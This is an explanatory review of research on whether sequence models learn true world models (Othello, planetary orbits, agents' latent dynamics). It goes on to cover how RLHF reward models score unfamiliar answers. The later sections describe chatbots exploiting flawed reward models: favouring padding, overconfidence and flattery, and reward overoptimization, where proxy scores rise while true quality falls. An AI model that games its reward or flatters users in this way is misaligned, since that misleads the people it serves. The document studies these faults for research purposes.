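Writing out the steps helps only partly. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) had GPT-4 decode such messages letter by letter, and its accuracy still ranged from 26% to 70% depending on how probable the answer was. In a follow-up the same year, McCoy and colleagues tested o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason before answering. It did much better overall but still got fewer than half of the least probable messages right, compared with over 90% of the most probable. It also used more reasoning on the improbable ones. Models have improved greatly since then, so these percentages don't measure what current ones can do.

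## Has a sequence model learned the rules behind its data, or only what prediction needs?

A sequence model can predict well without knowing the rules that produced its data. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler predicted planets' positions from the shapes of their orbits. Isaac Newton later derived those shapes from a law of gravity, which can also be used to solve many problems unrelated to orbits. A network that predicts planets' positions accurately might have learned something like Kepler's description, something like Newton's law, or neither. It may or may not have learned the world model behind the positions, meaning the underlying states that generate them and the rules governing those states.

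One way to find out is to look inside the network with a linear probe, a weighted sum of the network's internal values fitted to predict some quantity, such as which piece stands on a square of a chessboard. But a probe can pick up information that the network doesn't use. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) tested whether models trained on lists of chess moves used the board information that a probe read from them. They built an opponent that always chose the legal move that made the probe's reading of the board least accurate. If a model relied on what the probe reads, it should then have made more illegal moves. Against a model trained on 10 million random games, this opponent provoked an illegal move in 54% of attempts, compared with 67% for an opponent that moved at random and 97% for one that aimed directly for illegal replies.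 Balogh and Jelasity conclude that in most of their models the decoded board plays no causal role in the predictions.

### The inductive bias probe

Vafa and colleagues test how a pretrained model learns, not what its internal values contain. Any learner has to favour some functions over others, as the No Free Lunch theorem implies, and a model that has learned a world model should favour functions of that world model's states. Their inductive bias probe has four steps:

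1. Choose a world model to test for. It consists of a set of states and a function φ that gives the state φ(x) for each input x.
2. Generate many small datasets in which the output depends only on the state. If there are finitely many states, give each one the output 0 or 1 at random, then label 100 sampled inputs accordingly.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the pretrained model on each dataset.
4. Collect each copy's predictions for other inputs, and check whether they also depend only on the state.

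The probe doesn't grade the predictions as right or wrong, because a small dataset may leave the output for some states open. It compares predictions with each other. Let m_D(x) be the prediction for input x after fine-tuning on dataset D. The first measure is the inductive bias towards respecting state:

R-IB = share of cases with m_D(x) = m_D(x′), over datasets D and pairs of inputs with φ(x) = φ(x′)

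The second is the inductive bias towards distinguishing state:

D-IB = 1 − share of cases with m_D(x) = m_D(x′), over datasets D and pairs of inputs with φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)

For example, a walker on a line of numbered positions starts at position 1 and can step right (R), step left (L) or stay (S). The inputs are lists of moves, and the state is the walker's position. R and RRL both lead to position 2, while RR and RSR both lead to position 3. Each small dataset labels only R and RR. One learner bases its predictions on the walker's position. Another counts the R moves and ignores the rest, so it treats RRL like RR. The table gives their predictions for R, RRL, RR and RSR, in that order.

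| Labels for positions 2 and 3 | Learner that goes by position | Learner that counts R moves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 1 |
| 1 and 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |

Both learners get every training label right. Two pairs of inputs share a position, giving eight comparisons over the four datasets. The learner that goes by position gives matching answers in all eight, so its R-IB is 1. The learner that counts R moves gives matching answers in six, so its R-IB is 0.75. Four pairs have different positions, giving 16 comparisons. The position learner's answers differ in 8 of these and the R-counting learner's in 4, so their D-IBs are 0.5 and 0.25. A learner that always answered 0 would have an R-IB of 1 but a D-IB of 0, which is why the probe needs both measures.

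Even a perfect learner gets a D-IB of 0.5 here, because two positions receive the same random label half the time. Vafa and colleagues therefore rescale both measures so that a perfect model scores 1 and an uninformative one scores 0.

Requiring exact matches is too strict when states and outputs are continuous, so the general version of the probe measures how well the prediction for one input can be calculated from the prediction for another, across all the datasets. It then compares the result with the same measurement for an oracle, a learner that receives the true state as its input. If the model has learned the world model, pairs of inputs whose predictions are closely linked for the oracle should also have closely linked predictions for the model.

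### Planets and forces

For their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems and recorded the positions of the planets and the star at regular intervals, which gave about 20 billion tokens. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next token. Its predictions on new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit. Its average squared error even 100 steps ahead was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planets stay where they are.

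They then fine-tuned copies of the model on 100 small datasets whose outputs were simple functions of the Newtonian state (the masses and the relative positions and velocities). The copies often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

A more concrete test used the force itself. Newton's law gives the force between a planet and its star as

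F = G · m₁ · m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the true force at 1% of the points in our own solar system's orbits, and its predictions for the remaining points were poor. They also fine-tuned it on the size of the force in thousands of simulated systems, then used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits given numbers, to find out what law its predictions followed. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, including

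F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 · m₁)) and F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁)

The search found Newton's law every time when applied to an oracle that averaged the two most similar known states. But the search has to return a formula even when the numbers follow no law, so the model's formulas are good evidence that its predictions had no consistent pattern, not that the network contained five laws of gravity.

The comparison also favours the oracle, which was told each planet's mass, while the transformer saw only positions. The force on a planet depends on its mass, but its path hardly does, because the simulations ignore the pull of planets on each other and on the star. Some of the controls in *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (2026) are fairer because they give every model the masses and velocities. Vafa and colleagues partly dealt with the problem by including two labelled points from each test system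 in the fine-tuning data. They also trained a second transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses that circle their common centre, whose motion reveals both masses. It failed too, and this time the search returned F ∝ m₁/eʳ.

In a smaller experiment, three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) received a list of 450 positions with the force at ten of them, and were asked for the forces at the others. Most of the answers were poor. The prompt described the orbit but didn't identify the numbers as forces. Newton's law was surely in the models' training data, so the difficulty was recognizing that it applied.

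### Lattices and Othello

Planets have infinitely many possible states, so Vafa and colleagues also used two settings with finitely many. The first was the walker on a line, with up to five positions. The second was the board game Othello, where the input is a list of moves and the state is the whole board. They pretrained five kinds of network to predict the next move in random sequences. Each network's top prediction was a legal move more than 99% of the time in Othello and every time with the walker.

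The table gives the rescaled measures for five positions and for Othello. In each cell, the first number is for a network fine-tuned from random weights and the second is for a pretrained one. RNNs, LSTMs and the two Mamba models carry a fixed-size summary from one step to the next, while a transformer can access every earlier move.

| Network | Walker, R-IB | Walker, D-IB | Othello, R-IB | Othello, D-IB |
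|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.35 → 0.57 | 0.75 → 0.80 | 0.23 → 0.63 | 0.99 → 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.46 → 0.78 | 0.72 → 0.92 | 0.44 → 0.56 | 0.68 → 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.27 → 0.48 | 0.74 → 0.68 | 0.71 → 0.70 | 0.84 → 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.26 → 0.57 | 0.77 → 0.87 | 0.30 → 0.68 | 0.93 → 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.24 → 0.62 | 0.79 → 0.86 | 0.47 → 0.65 | 0.90 → 0.69 |

Pretraining on the walker data generally moved the networks towards the true positions, though the transformer gained least and got worse at telling positions apart. Scores were high with only two positions and fell as the number of positions grew.

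On Othello, the untrained transformer matched the pretrained one's R-IB of 0.70 and had a much better D-IB, so the 0.70 is not evidence that pretraining partly succeeded. Pretraining raised R-IB in the other four networks but lowered D-IB in all five, making them more likely to give the same answer for different boards.

These Othello scores come only from openings of up to ten moves. In randomly chosen games, two lists of moves almost never lead to the same board unless one is a reordering of the other, so a network could score well just by recognizing reorderings. Vafa and colleagues prevented this by using only lists that reorder the same moves.

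Pretraining did help in another test, where the networks learned to report after every move which colour had more discs. A transformer without pretraining got this right 75% of the time, and a pretrained one 96%. The pretrained transformer must therefore have had useful information about the board, even though it didn't group inputs by board when trained on a small set of arbitrary labels.

### Boards with the same legal moves

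If pretrained networks don't group Othello games by board, they might group them by the set of legal next moves, which is Vafa and colleagues' best candidate. A player must place a disc so that it traps a straight run of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Many discs don't lie on any run that the next player could trap, so two boards can differ in the colours of several discs and still allow exactly the same moves.

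To see whether this mattered, they fine-tuned pretrained models to output the whole board. The models often got squares wrong, but the incorrect board frequently had the same legal moves as the true one. Errors on random squares would have changed the legal moves much more often.

They then split D-IB into two parts, one for pairs of different boards with the same legal moves and one for pairs with different legal moves. A model that groups boards by their legal moves should score lower on the first part.

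| Network | Othello, same legal moves | Othello, different legal moves |
|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Mamba | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.55 | 0.69 |

All five networks had a lower score on the first part, and so did the walker, where positions 2, 3 and 4 each allow all three moves. The grouping is only a tendency, since the scores for boards with the same legal moves are well above zero. The comparison also doesn't rule out that boards with the same legal moves are more alike in other ways.

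The loss gives a reason to expect such a grouping. The walker chooses at random among the legal moves, so at positions 2, 3 and 4 the best possible prediction gives each move a probability of 1/3. A network that treats positions 2 and 3 as the same can still make that prediction. At position 1, though, moving left is illegal, and the best prediction is 1/2 for R and 1/2 for S. If a network treats positions 1 and 2 as the same and the two are equally common, its best prediction is the average, which is 5/12 for R, 5/12 for S and 1/6 for L. This raises its loss by about 0.13 nats per move. To minimise its loss on the next move, a network must therefore distinguish position 1 from position 2, but not position 2 from position 3.

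Whether the walker is at position 3 or 4 affects which later moves are possible. If it steps right from position 4, it reaches the end of the line and can't step right again, while from position 3 it still could. A network that carries forward only a fixed-size summary has to keep track of this difference. A transformer can work out the position again from the full list of moves, so the internal values behind one prediction don't have to contain everything that later predictions will need. This may be why the transformer did worst with the walker.

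Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, traced the effect to the training signal. They split the gradient at a given point in the sequence into three parts:

- The direct part comes from the prediction made at that point.
- The pre-cached part comes from later predictions, which can look up the internal values at that point through attention.
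- The shared part doesn't pass through those values at all, but it changes them because a transformer uses the same parameters at every point in the sequence.

They trained a transformer on Othello, retrained it from the same starting weights on the same data, and added up how far each part moved the network towards its final representation of each square. The direct part clearly helped with squares that affected the next legal moves (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 12.4), but there was no sign of an effect for the other squares (−4.7 to 2.7). The pre-cached and shared parts did help with those other squares, with intervals of 0.6 to 3.1 and 2.9 to 9.9 respectively.

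The network therefore learns about squares that don't matter for the next move, but less reliably. Linear probes decoded those squares less accurately than the others at every layer, and the gap grew towards the output. This fits both the grouping that Vafa and colleagues found and earlier work that decoded Othello boards from a network's internal values. The pre-cached part matters for language too. When Rofin and colleagues blocked it while training small models on children's stories, the loss rose from 2.53 to 3.29.

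The earlier decoding results also need a baseline. In 2022, Li and colleagues reported that nonlinear probes could read the state of Othello squares with 88 to 98% accuracy. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) examines how much of the board one could predict from facts such as who played on a square and how long ago, without working out any colour changes. Only accuracy above that level suggests that the network tracks the colour changes. On this test, the evidence for a world model is strongest when the probe predicts whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, rather than whether it is black or white.

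### Kepler's orbits and Newton's forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, argue that the planetary model failed because of how Vafa and colleagues set it up. Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins covering 100 astronomical units (one AU is the distance from the Earth to the Sun), and made each bin a separate token with its own random starting vector. At the start of training, neighbouring bins, 0.014 AU apart, were therefore as unrelated as bins on opposite sides of the solar system, and the network had to learn from the data which bins were close together.

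The trained model that Vafa and colleagues released only partly learned the map from tokens to coordinates. The best linear estimate of a coordinate from its token's vector had an R² of 0.86. If all bins count equally, that is a typical error of about 11 AU, more than the distance from the Sun to Saturn, which makes it hard to compute force accurately. But the network predicted positions very precisely, so the encoding must have kept some information about distance. Liu and colleagues accept that it might contain a better map in nonlinear form.

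In experiments with sine waves, they found that the quality of the map followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · V^1.33 / D^1.15

for V bins and D training tokens. Doubling the number of bins therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good.

Feeding in the coordinates as plain numbers avoids the problem, but Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues trace this to small errors that build up when a model predicts many steps ahead, because each prediction becomes part of the input for the next. Predicted planets often fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the input positions during training made the model much more robust to its own errors. With the best noise level, plain numbers worked better than bins at every data size tested. Without noise, bins could work better when there was plenty of data, as in the original experiment.

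Even then, the model didn't learn Newton's forces. The quantities it represented depended on its context length, the number of past positions in its input. The table gives the R² of the best linear probe.

| Context length | Force | Shape and orientation of the orbit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| 2 positions | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |

The difference makes sense given how one can calculate the next position. For a short time step Δt,

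next position ≈ 2 · (current position) − (previous position) + Δt² · acceleration

A model given only two positions has every term on the right side of the equation except the acceleration, which Newton's law gives. With 100 positions, a model can fit an ellipse to them and continue along it, as Kepler might have done.

The longer context also gave more accurate predictions. Suppose each position is off by about 0.1 and the time step is 0.2, as in these simulations. A velocity calculated from two positions is then off by about 0.7, while a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1 moves at a speed of 1. Fitting an ellipse to 100 positions averages out most of the noise. So if the only aim is to predict these orbits, Kepler's approach is better, and the loss does not favour Newton's. The model learned forces because the researchers limited its context to two positions, which they chose knowing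 that Newton's law needs no more. The training data also contained only single planets on ellipses, for which Kepler's description is correct. The two approaches would give different predictions for, say, three bodies of similar mass.

This reply weakens any claim that transformers can't learn Newtonian forces from positions, but it doesn't overturn the original result. Liu and colleagues read internal values with linear probes, while Vafa and colleagues tested what a model does when it adapts to a new task. A network could represent the force almost perfectly and still not use it after fine-tuning on a few examples, just as the chess models contained board states that they apparently didn't use. Liu and colleagues also set an easier task, because they gave the star the same mass in every simulation, so the force depends only on the planet's position. The original experiment varied both masses.

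### Agents that succeed with inaccurate models

Some agents learn an explicit model of their environment and use it to choose actions. An encoder turns observations into an internal state z, and a dynamics model predicts the next z from the current one and the agent's action. Researchers usually judge such agents by how much reward they earn. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, measured the accuracy of the internal predictions directly, with what they call latent rollout consistency:

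LRC(H) = R² between the z predicted H steps ahead and the z that the encoder computes from what actually happens

An accurate model scores 100% for every H. But a model whose internal state leaves out most of the environment can also score highly, because such a state can be very easy to predict. They therefore also checked whether positions and velocities could be read from z.

Three kinds of agent were tested on simple simulated tasks, such as swinging a pole upright on a moving cart. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 learn partly from reward, while LeWM is trained only to predict and does its planning afterwards. When the agents received exact positions and velocities, their internal predictions were fairly accurate. When they received images, the predictions were much worse, but the two agents trained partly on reward could still solve the tasks. On the pole task with images, TD-MPC2's LRC ten steps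 ahead was 30%. Supplying the true velocities raised it to 81% but hardly changed the reward.

LeWM had the opposite problem. When it received images, its LRC was 97% at ten steps, but it earned a reward of only 151, compared with 757 when it received exact states. Swinging the pole up takes a plan much longer than ten steps, and LeWM has no parts trained on reward to make up for errors further ahead.

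Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested whether such parts explained TD-MPC2's success. They removed the components that predict reward, estimate future reward and suggest actions, and planned with the dynamics model alone. Where LRC had been high, the agent did as well as before. On the pole task and a similar pendulum task with images, where LRC over longer horizons was close to zero, the reward fell sharply. The reward-trained parts had evidently compensated for the poor dynamics. The test does demand more of the dynamics model, which has to predict accurately over a longer horizon when there is no estimate of future reward, but people would want the same accuracy if they reused the model for a new task.

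In a version of TD-MPC2 trained on 30 tasks, reward and LRC were unrelated across tasks (correlation −0.11). These environments are simple and deterministic, and Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider present their results as counterexamples, not as a law about all such agents. The results still show that high reward doesn't guarantee an accurate model.

### Predicting more than the next token

If next-token prediction requires only some distinctions between states, a different objective might require more of them. The walker shows how. Two moves ahead, the best predictions for positions 2, 3 and 4 are no longer the same:

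| Current position | L | S | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4/18 | 7/18 | 7/18 |
| 3 | 6/18 | 6/18 | 6/18 |
| 4 | 7/18 | 7/18 | 4/18 |

A model that has to predict the next two moves therefore needs to distinguish all five positions. On a longer line, distinguishing every position would require predicting more moves ahead.

Training a model to predict several tokens ahead can also make it more likely to take invalid steps. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two paths, A → C → E and B → D → E. Because C and D both lead to E, training a simple model to predict E two steps after A strengthens its connections from A to both C and D. The model then gives more weight to A → D, a step that never occurs. In transformers trained to find routes through random networks of nodes, predicting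 four tokens instead of one lowered the total probability of legal moves from 99.5% to 98.5%. Training the transformers to predict their own later internal values as well raised it to 99.0%.

In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) train a transformer on next-token prediction and add a second objective. They train a small extra network to predict the transformer's next internal state from its current one and the next token, and train the transformer to make its states predictable in this way. They prove that if both kinds of prediction are perfect, the internal state contains all the information from past tokens needed to predict future ones.

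Suppose the transformer has the same internal state when the walker is at position 3 as when it is at position 4. A step to the right takes the walker to 4 or 5, positions that allow different moves, so next-token prediction requires two different internal states after the step. But the extra network receives the same internal state and the same move, so it can't predict two different results. To satisfy both objectives, the transformer must have different internal states at 3 and 4. The same argument then applies to 2 and 3, and it works on a line of any length.

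Teoh and colleagues compared the objectives on random taxi routes through Manhattan, where the true world model is the street map. All the models' top predictions were legal turns in ordinary use. The table shows how often each model produced valid routes between new pairs of places, how often it continued two routes the same way when they had reached the same intersection and had the same destination, and how often its routes were valid when the researchers replaced 75% of the turns with random legal ones.

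| Objective | Valid routes | Same continuation | Valid routes with detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 97.0% | 65% | 85% |
| Several tokens | 98.1% | 64% | 95% |
| Next token and next internal state | 98.7% | 71% | 95% |

The second column resembles R-IB but uses the training task instead of a new one. The internal-state objective improved this measure, but the model still treated the same situation differently in 29% of cases. Predicting several tokens helped with detours but did not make the continuations more consistent.

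Zhong and colleagues also tested Manhattan routes, but trained on the shortest ones. With random detours injected 1% of the time, 69% of the next-token model's routes remained valid. Predicting eight tokens raised this to 72%, and adding the internal-state target raised it to 73%. Teoh and colleagues got 85% from plain next-token prediction, even with far more detours. The variety of the training routes therefore probably mattered more than the objective, although the two studies differ in other ways.

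Teaching a model the rules more directly doesn't always help either. Balogh and Jelasity trained some of their chess models to give equal probability to every legal move instead of just predicting the move played. Among models trained on 10 million random games, an opponent that moved at random provoked an illegal reply from this kind in 87% of attempts, compared with 67% for models with ordinary next-token training. The rate was 70% for a next-token model also trained to output the board, so the extra training made little difference.

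For ordinary text, the gains so far are small. Teoh and colleagues trained language models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. Predicting internal states two steps ahead raised average accuracy on standard tests from 58.8% to 59.2%, but made next-token prediction slightly worse.

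## What do reward models favour in answers unlike those they were trained on?

A reward model is a network that scores answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. Developers train it on human comparisons between answers, then use its scores to train a second model, usually a chatbot. Researchers call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). As the chatbot changes, it starts to produce answers unlike those people compared, and its further training depends on scores that nobody has checked.

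### Learning from comparisons

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual steps. A language model writes two answers to each prompt, and a person picks the better one. The reward model starts as a copy of a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number r, the score. Training fits the scores to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

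The loss for each comparison is −ln of the probability the formula gives to the person's choice. If 73% of people prefer A to B, the average loss is lowest when r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.73/0.27), which is about 1.

Scores of 1 and 0 fit these choices, and so do scores of 101 and 100. This doesn't matter, because adding the same number to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change which answers are best. But if nobody has compared a third answer, C, with anything, the loss doesn't contain r(C), and −5 fits the data as well as 5 does. The network computes r(C) with the parameters it learned from other answers, and its inductive bias determines the result. Asking more people to compare A and B wouldn't show which value is right. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) points out that if the comparisons leave out the best answers, the data may not identify the reward for those answers.

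The chatbot's training then searches for answers with high scores. Let π(y) be the probability that the chatbot gives answer y to some prompt, and π₀(y) the probability before this training. Developers usually maximize the average, over the chatbot's own answers, of

r(y) − β · ln(π(y)/π₀(y))

The average of the logarithm is the KL divergence, which measures how far the chatbot has moved from its starting point, and β sets the penalty for moving. The best possible chatbot is

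π\*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, solve this equation for r(y) and substitute the result into the objective. The objective becomes β · ln Z minus β times the KL divergence between π and π\*, and that divergence is zero only when π = π\*.

Suppose the chatbot starts with probabilities of 50% for A, 49% for B and 1% for C, the scores of A and B are 1 and 0, and β = 1. If C happens to score 0, its probability after training is about 0.5%. If C happens to score 5 with the same human comparisons, its probability is about 45%, or 98% with β = 0.5.

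### Scoring every possible word

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) tested which one-token answers reward models score highest. They used the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had ten open models score every token in their vocabularies as the answer. The vocabularies include fragments of words and computer code, and contain about 128,000 tokens for models built on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma 2. The models had 2 to 27 billion parameters, and nearly all were in the top 20 of RewardBench, a public leaderboard.

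The table shows some of the results for two models from the same developer.

| | Built on Gemma 2 | Built on Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Among the highest scores | love, felicity, wonder, "sonder", hope | freedom, love, life, connection, imagination |
| Among the lowest scores | words for murder and rape, "Hitler", racial slurs | pieces of code, "jihadists", "homosexuals" |

"Sonder", a word invented in 2012, means the realization that every stranger has a life as complex as one's own. Low scores for code are reasonable, since code doesn't answer the question. The low scores for "homosexuals" and, in the other model, "blacks" are more worrying. Christian and colleagues suspect that such words appeared mostly in rejected answers, so the models learned to mark down the words themselves.

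The comparison with people used a website where about 12,500 visitors had made 1.8 million choices between pairs of things with Wikipedia pages. On these items, two reward models typically put about 78% of pairs in the same order, and a reward model agreed with the human ranking on about 65% (chance would give 50%). Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, but one ranked "Sports bra" first. People ranked "Black people" around 200th of some 7,500 items, while the models ranked it about 6,600th on average. The visitors weren't a representative sample and also saw pictures, so their ranking is only a rough standard, but that doesn't explain why the reward models disagree with each other.

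Asking for the "best" thing ever gave much the same scores as asking for the "greatest", but the scores for the "worst" were not simply the reverse. Many tokens scored badly as answers to both the "greatest" and "worst" questions, and a few, such as "depends" and "sonder", scored well on both. Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones. With the emotional tone of the words held constant, this effect was significant in five of the ten models for "greatest" and in eight for "worst". A word's frequency should have little to do with whether it names the worst thing ever, so the effect seems to be left over from learning to predict text.

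Scoring every possible longer answer would take far too long, so Christian and colleagues used a search that repeatedly swaps tokens to raise the score. For one reward model, it found high-scoring strings that no person would write, including one that ended "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!" A chatbot that stays close to its starting point would almost never produce such a string. The result shows that very unusual text can score highly, but not that ordinary training would find it.

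### Values from pretraining

Two reward models can differ because of their comparison data, their training settings or the language model they started from. In a later paper, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) separated these causes. They compared how reward models ranked words that psychologists associate with "agency" (such as success and ability) and "communion" (such as love and friendship) as answers to 54 versions of the question. Half the versions asked for something like the greatest thing ever, and half for the worst. On the positive versions, reward models built on Llama ranked agency words higher than those built on Gemma did, and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed on the negative versions.

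They then trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, using the same 77,000 comparisons and settings for both. The gap was widest at the start of training, narrowed during the first third, and then stopped narrowing. With another dataset, about 100,000 comparisons removed most of the gap. A pair of models trained by another group still had a large gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, though that group had used a method designed to preserve the original language model's abilities.

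Both models were trained with the same loss and data, so the remaining difference must come from the starting models. These also differ in size and architecture, which could contribute. But the original Llama and Gemma already showed the same preference for agency or communion words in the probabilities they assigned to them, before any training on human comparisons. Pretraining is therefore the most likely source.

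### Length, confidence and flattery

When reward models score full-length answers, their best-known preference is for longer ones. People often choose longer answers because they are often more thorough, so a reward model that scores length will fit many of the comparisons. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) suggests that the length preference arises this way, and that reward models may similarly favour flattery because annotators rewarded it.

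In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a wrong answer of about 184 words, a correct one of about 171 and a padded correct one of about 477. The oldest model did no better than chance at picking the unpadded correct answer over the wrong one, but it usually scored the padded correct answer above the wrong one. Padding had the opposite effect on several newer models, making them more likely to score the correct answer below the wrong one. Their developers had selected the training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

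All five models also gave lower scores to answers that expressed doubt. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure", the models were on average 22.6% less accurate at scoring it above a wrong answer. In a test of flattery, Fein and colleagues kept only questions that a reward model got right when the user offered no opinion. They then had the user suggest a wrong answer, and the models favoured that answer in 24 to 63% of cases.

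Changing the reward model's internal values reduced some of these faults. For length, the method was to find the difference between the average values for padded answers and for short ones, then remove that direction from every answer's values. This closed much of the gap on the mathematics problems, and the same method worked for expressions of doubt. It failed for flattery, because reducing agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with correct ones or did other damage.

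Removing one preference can make another matter more. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama chatbot against one of these five reward models and subtracted a penalty for every token in the answer. The answers became shorter but also more confident, and the chatbot got fewer open-ended factual questions right, while its score on a multiple-choice test didn't change. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy unchanged, so the penalty must have caused the shift in both. The reward model's bias against expressions of doubt probably contributed, since sounding certain was another way to score well.

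Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a successful repair from one that shifts the problem to another feature, even if the testers know the true quality of every answer. This is because the repaired scores lead the chatbot to new answers, and the fixed set may contain none of them. The researchers recommend training a chatbot on the repaired scores, or using them to pick the best of many answers, and then checking several features of the result. None of the 30 published repair methods they reviewed came with enough evidence of this kind.

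### Current benchmarks

Ordinary accuracy is a poor guide to these faults. The five models that Fein and colleagues studied averaged 70.1% on RewardBench 2, a general test of whether reward models pick the better answer. Removing the length direction clearly changed how the models treated padded answers, but it lowered their average accuracy only to 69.3%.

Newer benchmarks therefore use answers in which quality and style conflict, as in a cue-conflict test. *BiasReducer* (2026) builds one from real human choices, keeping pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer although the other was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. It also uses JudgeBiasBench, which covers seven superficial features, including length, assertiveness, flattery and appeals to authority.

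*HARVE* (2026) tests eight open reward models on pairs of a good answer and one altered to exploit a likely weakness. The models' average rate of scoring the good answer higher ranged from 67.5 to 84.1%. Every model did poorly in at least one category of alteration. When the alteration removed hedges, one model scored the good answer higher in only 21% of pairs. The largest model, with 20 billion parameters, did worse than several smaller ones in most categories.

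### Optimizing against an imperfect score

These faults matter more the harder a chatbot is trained to get high scores. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. It compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of its choices.

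The simplest way to use a proxy is best-of-n, which means generating n answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. Its KL divergence from the original chatbot is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for n = 1,000. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the true score followed

true score = d · (α − β · d)

where α and β depend on the proxy (this β is unrelated to the penalty). The true score rises at first, peaks at d = α/2β and then falls, while the proxy score keeps rising. If α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. Gao and colleagues fitted the formula with n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, β · ln d replaced β · d. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better true scores.

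Random error in the proxy isn't enough to explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, and the true score and the noise follow bell curves of equal width. The true score then rises, on average, half as fast as the proxy score, but it keeps rising. For it to fall, the noise must be of a different kind or the proxy's errors must get systematically worse among the answers it scores highest. An uncompared answer C whose score is far too high is one example.

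Four years later, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the best achievable true score depends on the number of comparisons, M. In their model, the true scores of different answers are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation s. For a chatbot with KL divergence K from its starting point, they prove that

gain in true score ≤ s · √(2 · min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

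where p is the chance that an answer is relevant to the prompt. The second limit comes from counting. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant, and the best of N draws from a bell curve is on average at most s · √(2 · ln N) above the mean. The comparisons contain no information about any other answer, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. With p = 1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises this limit only from 3.9s to 5.4s.

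Aouad and colleagues tested this by treating a 70-billion-parameter model's scores as the true ones, with proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The peak true score grew roughly like √(ln M), as predicted. For the smallest proxy, ln M fitted almost as well, but growth in proportion to M or √M did not.

The proof assumes that the comparisons reveal nothing about uncompared answers. Real reward models do generalize, and in this experiment they helped with prompts that were not in their training data. The ideal reward model in the proof also gives every uncompared answer the average score, so a chatbot trained with it would stop improving once it ran out of information but wouldn't get worse. A neural network can give an uncompared answer a very high score, and the chatbot then learns to produce that answer.

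### The reward hidden in a language model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a chatbot on human comparisons without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the formula for the best chatbot, π\*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)/Z, and solve it for the reward:

r(y) = β · ln(π\*(y)/π₀(y)) + β · ln Z

Z is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two answers. The Bradley-Terry formula becomes

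P(A preferred to B) = σ( β · ln(π(A)/π₀(A)) − β · ln(π(B)/π₀(B)) )

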